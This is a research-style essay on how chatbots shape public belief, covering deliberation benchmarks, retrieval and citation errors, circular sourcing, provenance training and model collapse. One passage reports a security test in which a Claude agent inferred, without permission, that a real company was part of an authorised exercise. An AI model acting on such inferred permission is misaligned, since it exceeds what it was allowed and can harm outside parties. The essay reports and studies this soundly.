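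### Whether training on checkable answers helps elsewhere

Developers can train models on mathematics, where answers can be checked, and hope that better reasoning carries over to ethics or history. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Its average score on four other tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, rose from 45.7 to 53.2 percent. The average fell to 21.1 percent for a version trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Those four tasks also have checkable answers, so the results don't show whether better reasoning carries over to questions without them.

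Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to the question by testing open-ended requests, with a model judge comparing each answer with a rival's. Their small model initially won 4.3 percent of these comparisons. Training on mathematics with a checker raised that to 29.9 percent. Training on open-ended requests, with rewards from a second model that had learned what people prefer, raised it to 61.2 percent. The two versions were about equally good at mathematics. Training on mathematics therefore improved open-ended answers, but much less than training on preferences directly. A higher win rate means that the judge chose the model's answers more often, which for a moral question could just mean that they matched current taste.

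The evidence on conceptual arguments is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were also better at judging critiques. But letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse when it did. They suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't transfer to conceptual arguments. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may differ.

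### Public deliberation as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges a chatbot's influence by comparing it with that of a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then takes the survey again. People who disagree about the right tax rate may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

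Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on subjects such as voting, energy, taxes and AI from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with their model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest talked to theirs about travel.

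The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. A link this strong would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time for the political proposals and 1 percent for those about AI. People who had talked about travel showed no such link, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused the shift. The six models had very similar effects.

But the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly with the chatbots, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but did not test this.

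Agreement between the polls and the chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two are not independent. Experts choose what goes into the briefing material, and the chatbots learned from what experts wrote. If the experts share a blind spot, both processes will shift people's views in the same direction. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concern how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot is a questionable source of information on that subject.

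The more basic objection is that people can dispute deliberation as a standard. Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process is free of bias, that deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions may not accept it as a measure of good influence. Someone who thinks moral knowledge comes from scripture or long practice has little reason to defer to a weekend of discussion among strangers. Deliberation also can't expose a mistake that nearly everyone in the room makes. In a society that took slavery for granted, a well-run poll might have changed few minds, and a chatbot that argued for abolition would then have scored badly against it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot's influence could sometimes be better than a poll's. They recommend investigating large differences between the two case by case and warn against training models to match the polls.

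### Better arguments or fewer dissenters

A country divided over assisted dying might come to agree after ten years of using chatbots. Perhaps people heard the strongest arguments on each side and rejected the weaker case. Cooper's raters converged in roughly this way, since they had to give reasons for every change and still disagreed when they had no more reasons to offer. On this view, the earlier disagreement came partly from ignorance, and its disappearance does no harm.

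The agreement could also mean that models seldom repeated the minority's case, so fewer people heard it each year. Qiu and colleagues argue that lock-in extends to such questions, since a population may converge on harmful beliefs, such as those behind slavery and racism, even where there is no objective truth. Calling a belief harmful is also a moral judgment, so people who share the consensus would not see the problem.

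Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by setting up many separate groups, some starting with a majority for assisted dying and others with a majority against, and having each group talk to a model that learns from it. The groups should end up with similar views if arguments drive the convergence, but close to their own starting majorities if repetition does. A bias built into the model would also lead all the groups to similar views, so the experiment would need several models with different biases. The six models in *DeliberationBench* had similar effects, which suggests that such models may be hard to find.

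### Stating doubt and giving several views

A model could avoid much of this problem by not giving a single answer to a contested question, though the benefit depends on how it presents the alternatives. In the earlier loop example, a fifth of the text in each round repeats the model's answer, and the rest keeps the previous round's mix of views. The table shows the share of text that supports a minority view after five such rounds.

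| How the model answers | Minority view starts at 40% | Minority view starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the majority view | 13% | 0.7% |
| Gives both views in proportion to their support | 40% | 2% |
| Gives both views equal space | 47% | 34% |

Giving every view equal space protects a serious minority view, but it also spreads a fringe belief to a third of all text. Giving views space in proportion to how many people hold them keeps the minority view from disappearing and the fringe belief from spreading, but it doesn't correct errors, because mistaken views keep their share too. To improve beliefs, a model would have to weight views by the strength of the arguments for them, and its judgment of those arguments may contain the same errors. Stating an honest probability, such as 60 percent, leaves room for dissent, but on a moral question no record of outcomes can show whether that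 number was right.

There is little direct evidence for either remedy. In a study by He and colleagues, prompting models to challenge their own first opinions changed the average M from 0.075 to 0.072, well within the margin of error. Results from deliberative polls are more encouraging. Participants read balanced material and ended up less divided by party, but they also met people who disagreed with them, which may have mattered more than the reading.

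### Measurements that need no ground truth

Consistency is the easiest thing to measure. Awuni and colleagues showed judges the same two answers in both orders, and the judges changed their verdict 55.4 percent of the time. A judge that picks one of the answers with probability p, regardless of order, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50 percent. The judges were less consistent than a coin toss because they tended to choose whichever answer came first. Researchers can test consistency on moral questions in the same way, for instance by rewording a dilemma or changing the politics of the person who asks. These tests can catch only some errors, since mistaken beliefs can be perfectly consistent.

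Response to new evidence is harder to measure. In the forecasts, He and colleagues found that models with an M further from zero were also less accurate, which supports using the score where accuracy is unknown. But a model that never changes its beliefs also has an M of zero. The score can also be positive when a model responds well to evidence. If its initial opinions are underconfident, good evidence will predictably push them further in the same direction. The link with poor accuracy counts against this explanation for forecasts, but accuracy can't be checked on contested questions. A useful additional test would be to give the model a relevant fact and see whether its belief changes. For example, someone who accepts fishing because they think fish feel no pain should become less sure that fishing is acceptable when they read good evidence that fish do.

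Counting minority views also requires care, because the standard deviation, which Hewitt and colleagues used, measures how far apart opinions are rather than how many there are. On a scale from 0 to 10, a public split evenly between 0 and 10 has a standard deviation of 5, while one spread evenly over all eleven points has a standard deviation of only 3.2. The diversity measure that Wright and colleagues applied to chatbot claims would give 2 for the first public and 11 for the second.

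Neither number shows why a view is disappearing. To learn more, researchers could ask a varied panel, including people who have had little contact with chatbots, to rate the best arguments for the view every few years. If the view kept losing supporters while the panel found the case for it as strong as ever, better arguments probably wouldn't explain the decline.

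## Whether retrieval ties answers to evidence

Many questions people ask chatbots have answers that somebody has already found and written down. Retrieval lets a model look them up, so a new measurement can reach users within hours rather than after the next round of training. But a search can just as quickly return something an earlier chatbot made up.

### From query to citation

Suppose someone asks a model how many people died in a recent earthquake. The model turns the question into search terms, and a search engine ranks the pages that match them. The model then reads some of the top results, writes an answer and attaches links. Any of these steps can introduce an error.

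| Step | How an error gets in | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The search terms assume a false claim, as in "bixonimania treatment" | A second search in neutral words |
| Ranking | Copies of one early report fill the top results | Grouping copies together |
| Reading | The model takes an estimate for a final count, or satire for news | Rereading the passage |
| Answer | The model fills a gap from memory, or joins two facts that no page joins | Comparing each sentence with the pages |
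| Citation | The link leads to a page that doesn't contain the claim | Opening the link |

Users see only the answer and the links, so opening a link is usually the only check they can make. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

"Deep research" tools, which write long reports, add more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which several research agents each write a one-page note with its own numbered references, and another agent writes the report from those notes. Reference 3 in one note may be a different page from reference 3 in the next, so the writing agent can easily attach the wrong source. The study's annotators compared the reports with the notes, so a sentence could match a note and still misstate the original page if the research agent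 had misread it.

### Answering from memory

Without retrieval, a model relies on what it retained from training, and readers have no page to compare its answer with. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this situation. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, and defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

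The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it doesn't show how many of its answers are wrong. The table gives that figure, calculated from the results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with partial answers excluded.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7% |
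| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three, but about a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong. The extra correct answers may be worth the errors to a user who can check them, but probably not for the belief loop, because a wrong answer can end up on a web page, whereas "I don't know" adds nothing false. The questions are hard, since Artificial Analysis removed those that most models had mastered, so the share of wrong answers should be lower in everyday use.

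Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. By November it had risen to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models gained 10 points in accuracy between Argon and Carbon, but their hallucination rate rose from 4 to 11 percent.

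### Links and accuracy

A link at the end of an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 attached at least one link to 97.8 percent of its answers about news and was right 85.0 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro attached links to only 84.7 percent and was right 93.7 percent of the time. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31. With only six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a real relationship is still possible. Answers in Hindi had fewer citations and more errors, probably because the search found too little relevant material, which would mean the failure occurred at the ranking step.

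One of the largest studies of AI assistants and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists judged 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent and a significant accuracy problem in 20 percent. At least 11 percent of the answers therefore had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem. A reader who opened the link in one of these answers might wrongly conclude that the answer was false.

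The 31 percent includes answers that gave no source at all, so it is not the share of citations that fail. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, and without it the overall figure would have been 18 percent. The journalists also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have led assistants to cite a broadcaster whose pages didn't contain the answer.

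Assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Retrieval should matter most for breaking news, because a model's training data contains nothing about it. But early reports conflict, and a page that was accurate when published can be wrong within hours.

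These assistants are now more than a year old, and they were already improving. The share of BBC-judged answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent. The use of chatbots for news has also grown, from about 7 percent of respondents to 10 percent in a year, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

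Measuring how much retrieval improves accuracy would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without search. None of these figures comes from such a test. Artificial Analysis tests recall of difficult facts and the broadcasters tested search on questions about the news, so the difference between their error rates doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

### Overstating what a source contains

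An answer can also cite a relevant page but misrepresent it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested this by asking six AI systems whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. When the researchers supplied the papers, the systems described some as near matches for the question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims.

When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones, which raised the share of correct claims from 32 to 64 percent. The sample is small, but rereading a source seems to be a useful check even when the model that made the mistake does it. It also takes little compute, so developers could have a model do it before every answer.

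On a different set of questions, 58 to 90 percent of the wrong claims, depending on the system, appeared in answers that correctly described the question as open. A grader who checked only the conclusion could therefore mark the answer right and miss its false description of a paper. If a researcher copies that description into a literature review, the next model will find it in a published source.

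The search also affected the conclusion. OpenAI's Astra classified 8 percent of the questions as open when it searched for papers, but 30 percent when the researchers gave it the papers it had found. The questions came from accepted papers, whose authors presumably thought the questions were new.

### When a claim becomes its own source

Suppose a chatbot guesses the year a small museum opened, and a travel writer copies it into a blog post, which a search engine then indexes. The next time someone asks, the chatbot retrieves the post and gives the same year, now with a link. This circular sourcing makes the guess look better supported without making it more likely to be true. The risk is greatest for obscure subjects, because the blog post may be the only page about the small museum, while a false date for the Louvre would compete with thousands of correct pages.

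Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, followed much of this path, from chatbots into a peer-reviewed paper and apparently back again. The person who invented it did so deliberately and was watching for the results. A loop that began with a model's guess would be harder to notice, because nobody would have recorded where it started.

Even professionals can struggle to trace a claim to its origin. In the EBU study, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the quoted material. For another claim, about which groups the gesture was meant to attract, Gemini named a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a Le Monde article, which was behind a paywall, and the reviewers could not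 tell who had originally made the claim.

Researchers can trace a claim more reliably if they mark it in advance. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) used posts containing distinctive names, phrases or numbers, and monitored AI search engines for both the markers and links to the posts. Both are needed because an answer can link to a page without using it. Researchers could also use this method to detect circular sourcing, by checking whether other people's pages pick up a marker from a chatbot and whether AI answers then cite those pages as separate sources. They would have to use harmless claims and remove them afterwards.

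The web contains plenty of AI text that could lead to circular sourcing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of 2,089 undisclosed AI-generated news websites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that if search engines picked pages at random, an answer with four links would cite at least one page containing AI text 40 percent of the time when drawing from the most heavily linked sites, and 67 percent of the time when drawing from the whole web. But search engines don't pick at random, and a page containing AI text isn't necessarily circular, since a reporter may have used a chatbot to tidy up notes from the scene.

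Even a few retrieved pages that repeat a model's own earlier answers can make agreement much less informative. Suppose a page on a yes-or-no question is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the model. If the page agrees with the model's answer, it should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 9. If one page in ten instead repeats the model's earlier answer, and the model can't tell which, agreement should multiply the odds by only 4.8.

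### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a report came from, including which earlier reports it relies on. A reader with this record can count observations instead of reports, and so avoid counting the same observation twice.

Four reports that support the same yes-or-no claim may contain only two observations. For example, the first might describe a measurement, the second quote the first, the third summarise the second, and the fourth describe a separate measurement by someone else. If each person who took a measurement has been right seven times and wrong once before, a standard Bayesian estimate puts their reliability at (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80 percent, so each observation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. Someone who started at 50 percent should end up at 94 percent. Counting all four reports as observations would give 99.6 percent.

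Models don't by default distinguish repeated evidence from independent evidence. Huang and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that repetition can reverse a model's preference between two sources, and Naphade found that paraphrases of one source can outweigh independent support.

In the October 2026 experiment described earlier, Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to discount relayed reports. They wrote several versions of each case and trained the models on how their beliefs should change between versions. Adding a copy should leave the belief unchanged, while adding a new measurement should shift it by the correct Bayesian amount, however many copies came before.

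A model trained this way could learn to ignore all later reports. A test for this kept a report's author and result the same and changed only whether it was a copy or a new measurement. Models trained only on correct answers to separate cases distinguished copies from new measurements by just 3 and 7 percent of the correct amount. After the new training, the figures were 78 and 77 percent. Errors in responding to new evidence also fell by 41 and 44 percent.

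Huang and colleagues then simulated a belief loop with three rounds. In each round, between one and three simulated people repeated the model's answer back to it, with more of them doing so when the model was confident and they trusted it. Trust followed the rule

new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × the model's confidence.

The new training reduced the drift in the model's belief and the errors that followed by 65 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the measure.

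The setting was narrow, since every question had a yes-or-no answer and a formula simulated the people in the loop. The new training used 13 versions of each case and the ordinary training used only seven, which may account for part of the gain. The experiment shows that small models can learn to use provenance when the prompt supplies it, but it does not address the harder problem of obtaining provenance.

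### True fragments and unsupported links

A model can know where each report came from and still make mistakes in combining them. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models posts about six news events. The posts were all truthful, but their arrangement suggested claims that none of them established. Across 1,090 such claims, 12 of the 14 models accepted the suggestion more than 65 percent of the time, often with high confidence.

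In one case, according to the posts, a police officer was there when the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo began, and he later died. A model concluded that he was the first victim. In another case, a model mistook a count of 13 people for the number of hostages in a Sydney café. Someone who checked each post separately would have found nothing wrong.

Rechecking the same posts didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs of a model, and separately had a judge model review the posts along with the five reports. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent with both methods. Five runs of one model tend to make the same mistake, and the judge model read five confident explanations supporting it.

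The researchers chose the posts to mislead, so models should make this mistake much less often with ordinary news. But models can also make it when nobody has arranged the evidence. Hu and colleagues mention a security test reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of an authorised exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems were accessible from the exercise network, but neither fact gave the agent permission.

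When models saw the verdict of a program that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim, their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model and the setting. The check suits claims about a single fact, such as a number or a name. As a strict rule, it would also reject sound conclusions that need evidence from two pages, such as the painter's home province in Abreu and colleagues' example. A model could instead present such a conclusion as its own inference, so that people don't repeat it as something a source reported.

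### Telling observations from copies

Retrieval adds evidence to the belief loop when at least one source reports an independent observation and the model can distinguish that source from the copies. Suppose one page reports a new measurement of lead in a town's water, and nine pages repeat an older one. A model that counts pages will favour the old figure by nine to one. A model that can trace the nine pages to their shared origin can instead compare the two measurements by date and method. Without the new measurement, even a perfect record of provenance could only show that all the pages rest on a single test.

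Ratings of source quality don't make this distinction. *NewsBench* (2026) sorts the sources that chatbots cite into six types, from primary and scholarly to commercial and informal. A source's type suggests how careful its author was, but not whether the author observed anything. A scholarly review may repeat a figure its authors never checked, while an informal post may come from the resident who tested the water.

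Software can sometimes detect afterwards which sources copied from others. Huang and colleagues cite methods by Dong and colleagues that infer copying from how closely sources agree and when they update. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence, because two sites can easily publish the same correct date independently but are less likely to publish the same wrong one. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence with chatbots, because different models often make the same mistake without copying each other. Chatbots also reword what they pass on, which defeated the copy-detection software in Metales and colleagues' test.

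Recording a claim's origin at the time of writing is more reliable. When the 3SUM assumption was refuted, researchers could find the affected theorems because each one was stated with the assumption it relied on. If the nine pages about the town's water cited the test behind their figure, a search engine could count that test once. If the laboratory later withdrew the result, the engine could also identify the nine pages it should no longer rely on.

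## Whether enough new human observation keeps coming in

Someone has to take the second water sample and publish the result. AI could reduce the supply of such observations if machine-written text crowds out human reports in training data, or if people who get their answers from a chatbot stop publishing what they find out. Research on the first possibility mostly concerns model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data.

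### A distribution refitted to its own samples

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known warning in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

A bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose people's estimates of some quantity follow a normal distribution with variance σ². A model learns the mean and variance from 100 of these estimates and generates 100 estimates of its own. The next model learns from those, and so on. Each model calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the mean of its sample. That mean lies a little closer to the sampled points than the true mean does, so with n samples the expected result is

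σ² × (n − 1)/n.

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original. By then the mean has also drifted, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last model's estimates are therefore less spread out than people's were, but they center on the wrong value.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analyse this version in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. The correction keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in every run still eventually shrinks to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. After 100 generations, the typical run has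 about 36 percent of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average at its original level.

The process is slow when samples are large. With a million samples per generation and no correction, expected variance takes about 10,000 generations to fall by 1 percent. Rare items disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues show that a word used 100 times in the original text has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 generations, whereas a word used once will probably vanish within ten.

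Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity rose at first but then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level, so the damage was limited. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation.

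### Keeping the old data

Existing web data remains available after a model is trained on it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore tested whether adding new synthetic data to everything collected before gives different results from replacing the data in each generation. They trained series of small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, of which even the "real" ones were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replacement increased the error at every model size, while accumulation left it level or reduced it. For images of faces, accumulation only slowed the increase in error, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

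The paper also proves a bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. There are T real observations with noise of variance σ². Each later generation takes the same inputs, replaces the outcomes with the last model's predictions plus new noise, and fits a new model. If E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of a model fitted only to the real data, the expected error after n generations is

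data replaced: E × n

data accumulated: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6.

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times E with replacement and 1.63 times E with accumulation. Accumulation keeps the error lower because the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted model 1/i as much as it would with replacement, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

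The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, T is at least d + 2, and all batches are the same size. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of models.

For beliefs, the most important assumption is that each generation's noise is independent and averages zero. Suppose instead that every generation of models adds the same small error c, perhaps because they all exaggerate in the same direction. With accumulation, the total error after n generations is c × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 4.2c after 100 generations, 6.5c after 1,000, and grows without limit. With replacement, it would be 99c after 100 generations. Keeping old data therefore still helps a great deal, but like averaging, it controls random errors much better than shared ones.

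### How much real data is enough

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict all this because it finds that simply mixing real and synthetic data doesn't prevent collapse. Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any loss compared with training on real data alone as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit. In the regression example, accumulation leaves the error permanently up to 64 percent higher, which is collapse under the first definition but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. But they do expect models to lose some rare data, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

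Synthetic data can even help when new real data arrive in every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that if each round brings equal amounts of both, the best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The simplest case is estimating a mean. Let w be the weight on the real data and v the long-run error variance, measured in units of what one real batch would give alone. The synthetic batch carries the last model's error plus its own sampling noise, so

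v = w² + (1 − w)²(1 + v).

At w = 0.618, v is also 0.618, a 38 percent improvement over using only the newest real batch. The synthetic data help because the last model retains some information from the earlier real batches, but they do harm once their weight exceeds two-thirds. Keeping the earlier batches would work better than relying on synthetic data.

Preserving rare cases may take much more human data. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive an amount of human data that guarantees stability, and argue that earlier work understated the requirement by using a measure of distance that makes very different distributions look close. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 percent and the temperature is 1, their guarantee requires human data to outnumber synthetic data by at least 20,000 to one. This amount is sufficient but not necessary. With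 perfect learning at temperature 1, any constant share of human data is enough, as in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

Experiments with language models suggest more practical proportions. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same text-prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on machine-written textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web pages. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of synthetic data was about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 6 billion.

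Neither result covers training each model on the previous one's output. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, kept drifting under this repeated training even when 10 percent of the data in every round was fresh.

### Filters and other models

Developers rarely train on model output without filtering it first. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of filtering over many rounds of retraining. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits it produced degenerated without a filter, but with one they ended up looking about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

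The filter supplied information that the 500 images lacked, but a filter can also pass on its own errors. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that the model eventually converges on the value at the centre of the filter's knowledge. A stricter filter changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. Suppose the truth is 100, the model starts at 95 and the filter is centred on 110. The model's error falls from 5 to 0 as it reaches 100, then grows towards 10 as it approaches 110. A developer who stopped measuring after the first few rounds would see only the improvement.

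Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that models trained on each other's output pick up concepts missing from their own data but also become more alike. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 small models, then retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over all ten. With larger models, the best number rose to 16. Part of the advantage may come from each model training on less of the degraded text. The models also learned from separate pieces of text, whereas companies train on much of the same web, so several competing chatbots probably provide less variety than the experiment did.

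Human data doesn't protect a model from collapse if the model also trains on the output of another model that receives none. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent models and data sources as a network. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains half on A's output and half on human data. Both collapse, because A's error grows without limit, and so does the half of it that passes to B. If A also received human data, both could remain stable.

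The mathematics therefore gives little reason to expect models to become useless as long as developers keep their archives and some real data keeps arriving, though rare facts and shared biases are more of a concern. But these papers mostly measure how faithfully a model reproduces its original data, which they treat as correct.

### Fresh text and fresh evidence

Marchi and colleagues note that "human data" in their model means data from any fixed outside source, whoever or whatever produced it. People's writing in a belief loop isn't a fixed source, so new human text may contain no new evidence. A lot of new evidence can also come from text that no human wrote.

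| | Repeats earlier text | Reports a new observation |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A blog post that puts a chatbot's answer into the author's own words | A nurse's account of an unexpected side effect |
| A machine wrote it | A chatbot's summary of that blog post | A sensor's hourly log of lead in tap water |

A developer who removed all machine-written text would keep the blog post and lose the sensor's log. The rephrased pages in Kang and colleagues' experiment belong in the lower left cell. They helped the model learn more quickly from what the web already contained, but they couldn't add any new information about the world.

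Estimates of how much of the web AI writes don't measure the supply of evidence, and they vary widely. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of up to 74 percent of newly indexed pages, but describes it as a projection. The figure also includes pages that AI only modified.

### What people still publish

Programming shows the clearest sign that the supply of new human observation is shrinking. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received 1,442 questions in July 2026, about 99 percent fewer than at its peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). At July's rate, the site would receive about 17,000 questions a year, compared with more than 1.3 million in 2022, and there was no sign of a recovery. The fall since January may be much smaller than the factor of thirty the article reports, because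 its January figure was only that the volume had dropped below 50,000 a month.

AI is not the only likely cause of the decline. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* counts each month's questions through the site's official interface and finds that they peaked long before generative AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* also dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT, but finds that it became steeper afterwards. Newcomers also had reasons to leave. PPC Land mentions a sample of 968 posts by new users, of which 49 percent were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. But unfriendly moderation was already an old problem by 2022, so it doesn't easily explain the timing of the collapse. Comparing the site with similar forums whose users had little access to chatbots would help separate the causes.

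The fall in questions also overstates the loss of evidence. If a thousand beginners ask a chatbot how to sort a list instead of posting the same question again, no evidence is lost. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* suggests that as routine questions move to AI, the site may shrink and become more specialised. But questions have fallen by 99 percent, so unless fewer than one in a hundred was new, people have also stopped posting some new problems.

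Programmers may now report those problems elsewhere, including to the chatbot itself. Someone who tells a chatbot that its fix failed, and then what worked, supplies new evidence. That evidence reaches one company instead of the public, and it helps later users only if the company learns from it. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people's genuine interactions with models to become more valuable over time for similar reasons.

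The evidence on Wikipedia is about readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reports that a surge of visits from Brazil turned out to come from bots posing as people, and that the decline appeared only after the foundation improved its bot detection. Both that article and Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* report that the foundation blames AI and social media, but the page views can't show how much each contributed.

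404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers. This is a forecast, and the fall in visits doesn't establish that editing will fall too. Most readers never edit, so the site could lose 8 percent of its visits and hardly any of its editors. Wikipedia also tells its editors to summarise published sources, not add their own findings. Losing editors would therefore mainly weaken the checking and organising of evidence, and only indirectly its supply.

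Small languages are more exposed, because a few people can write most of the online text in them. Suppose native speakers have written 1,000 articles for their language's Wikipedia, and an enthusiast who doesn't speak it adds 4,000 machine translations. If the translation program always uses the wrong word for some common term, the wrong word may be four times as frequent as the right one. A model trained on these articles and sampled near temperature zero would use the wrong word every time, and later translation programs could learn it from there. The number of articles would have grown fivefold without native speakers adding anything. Fluent readers would have to check a random sample of articles to notice the problem.

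### When the supply is sufficient

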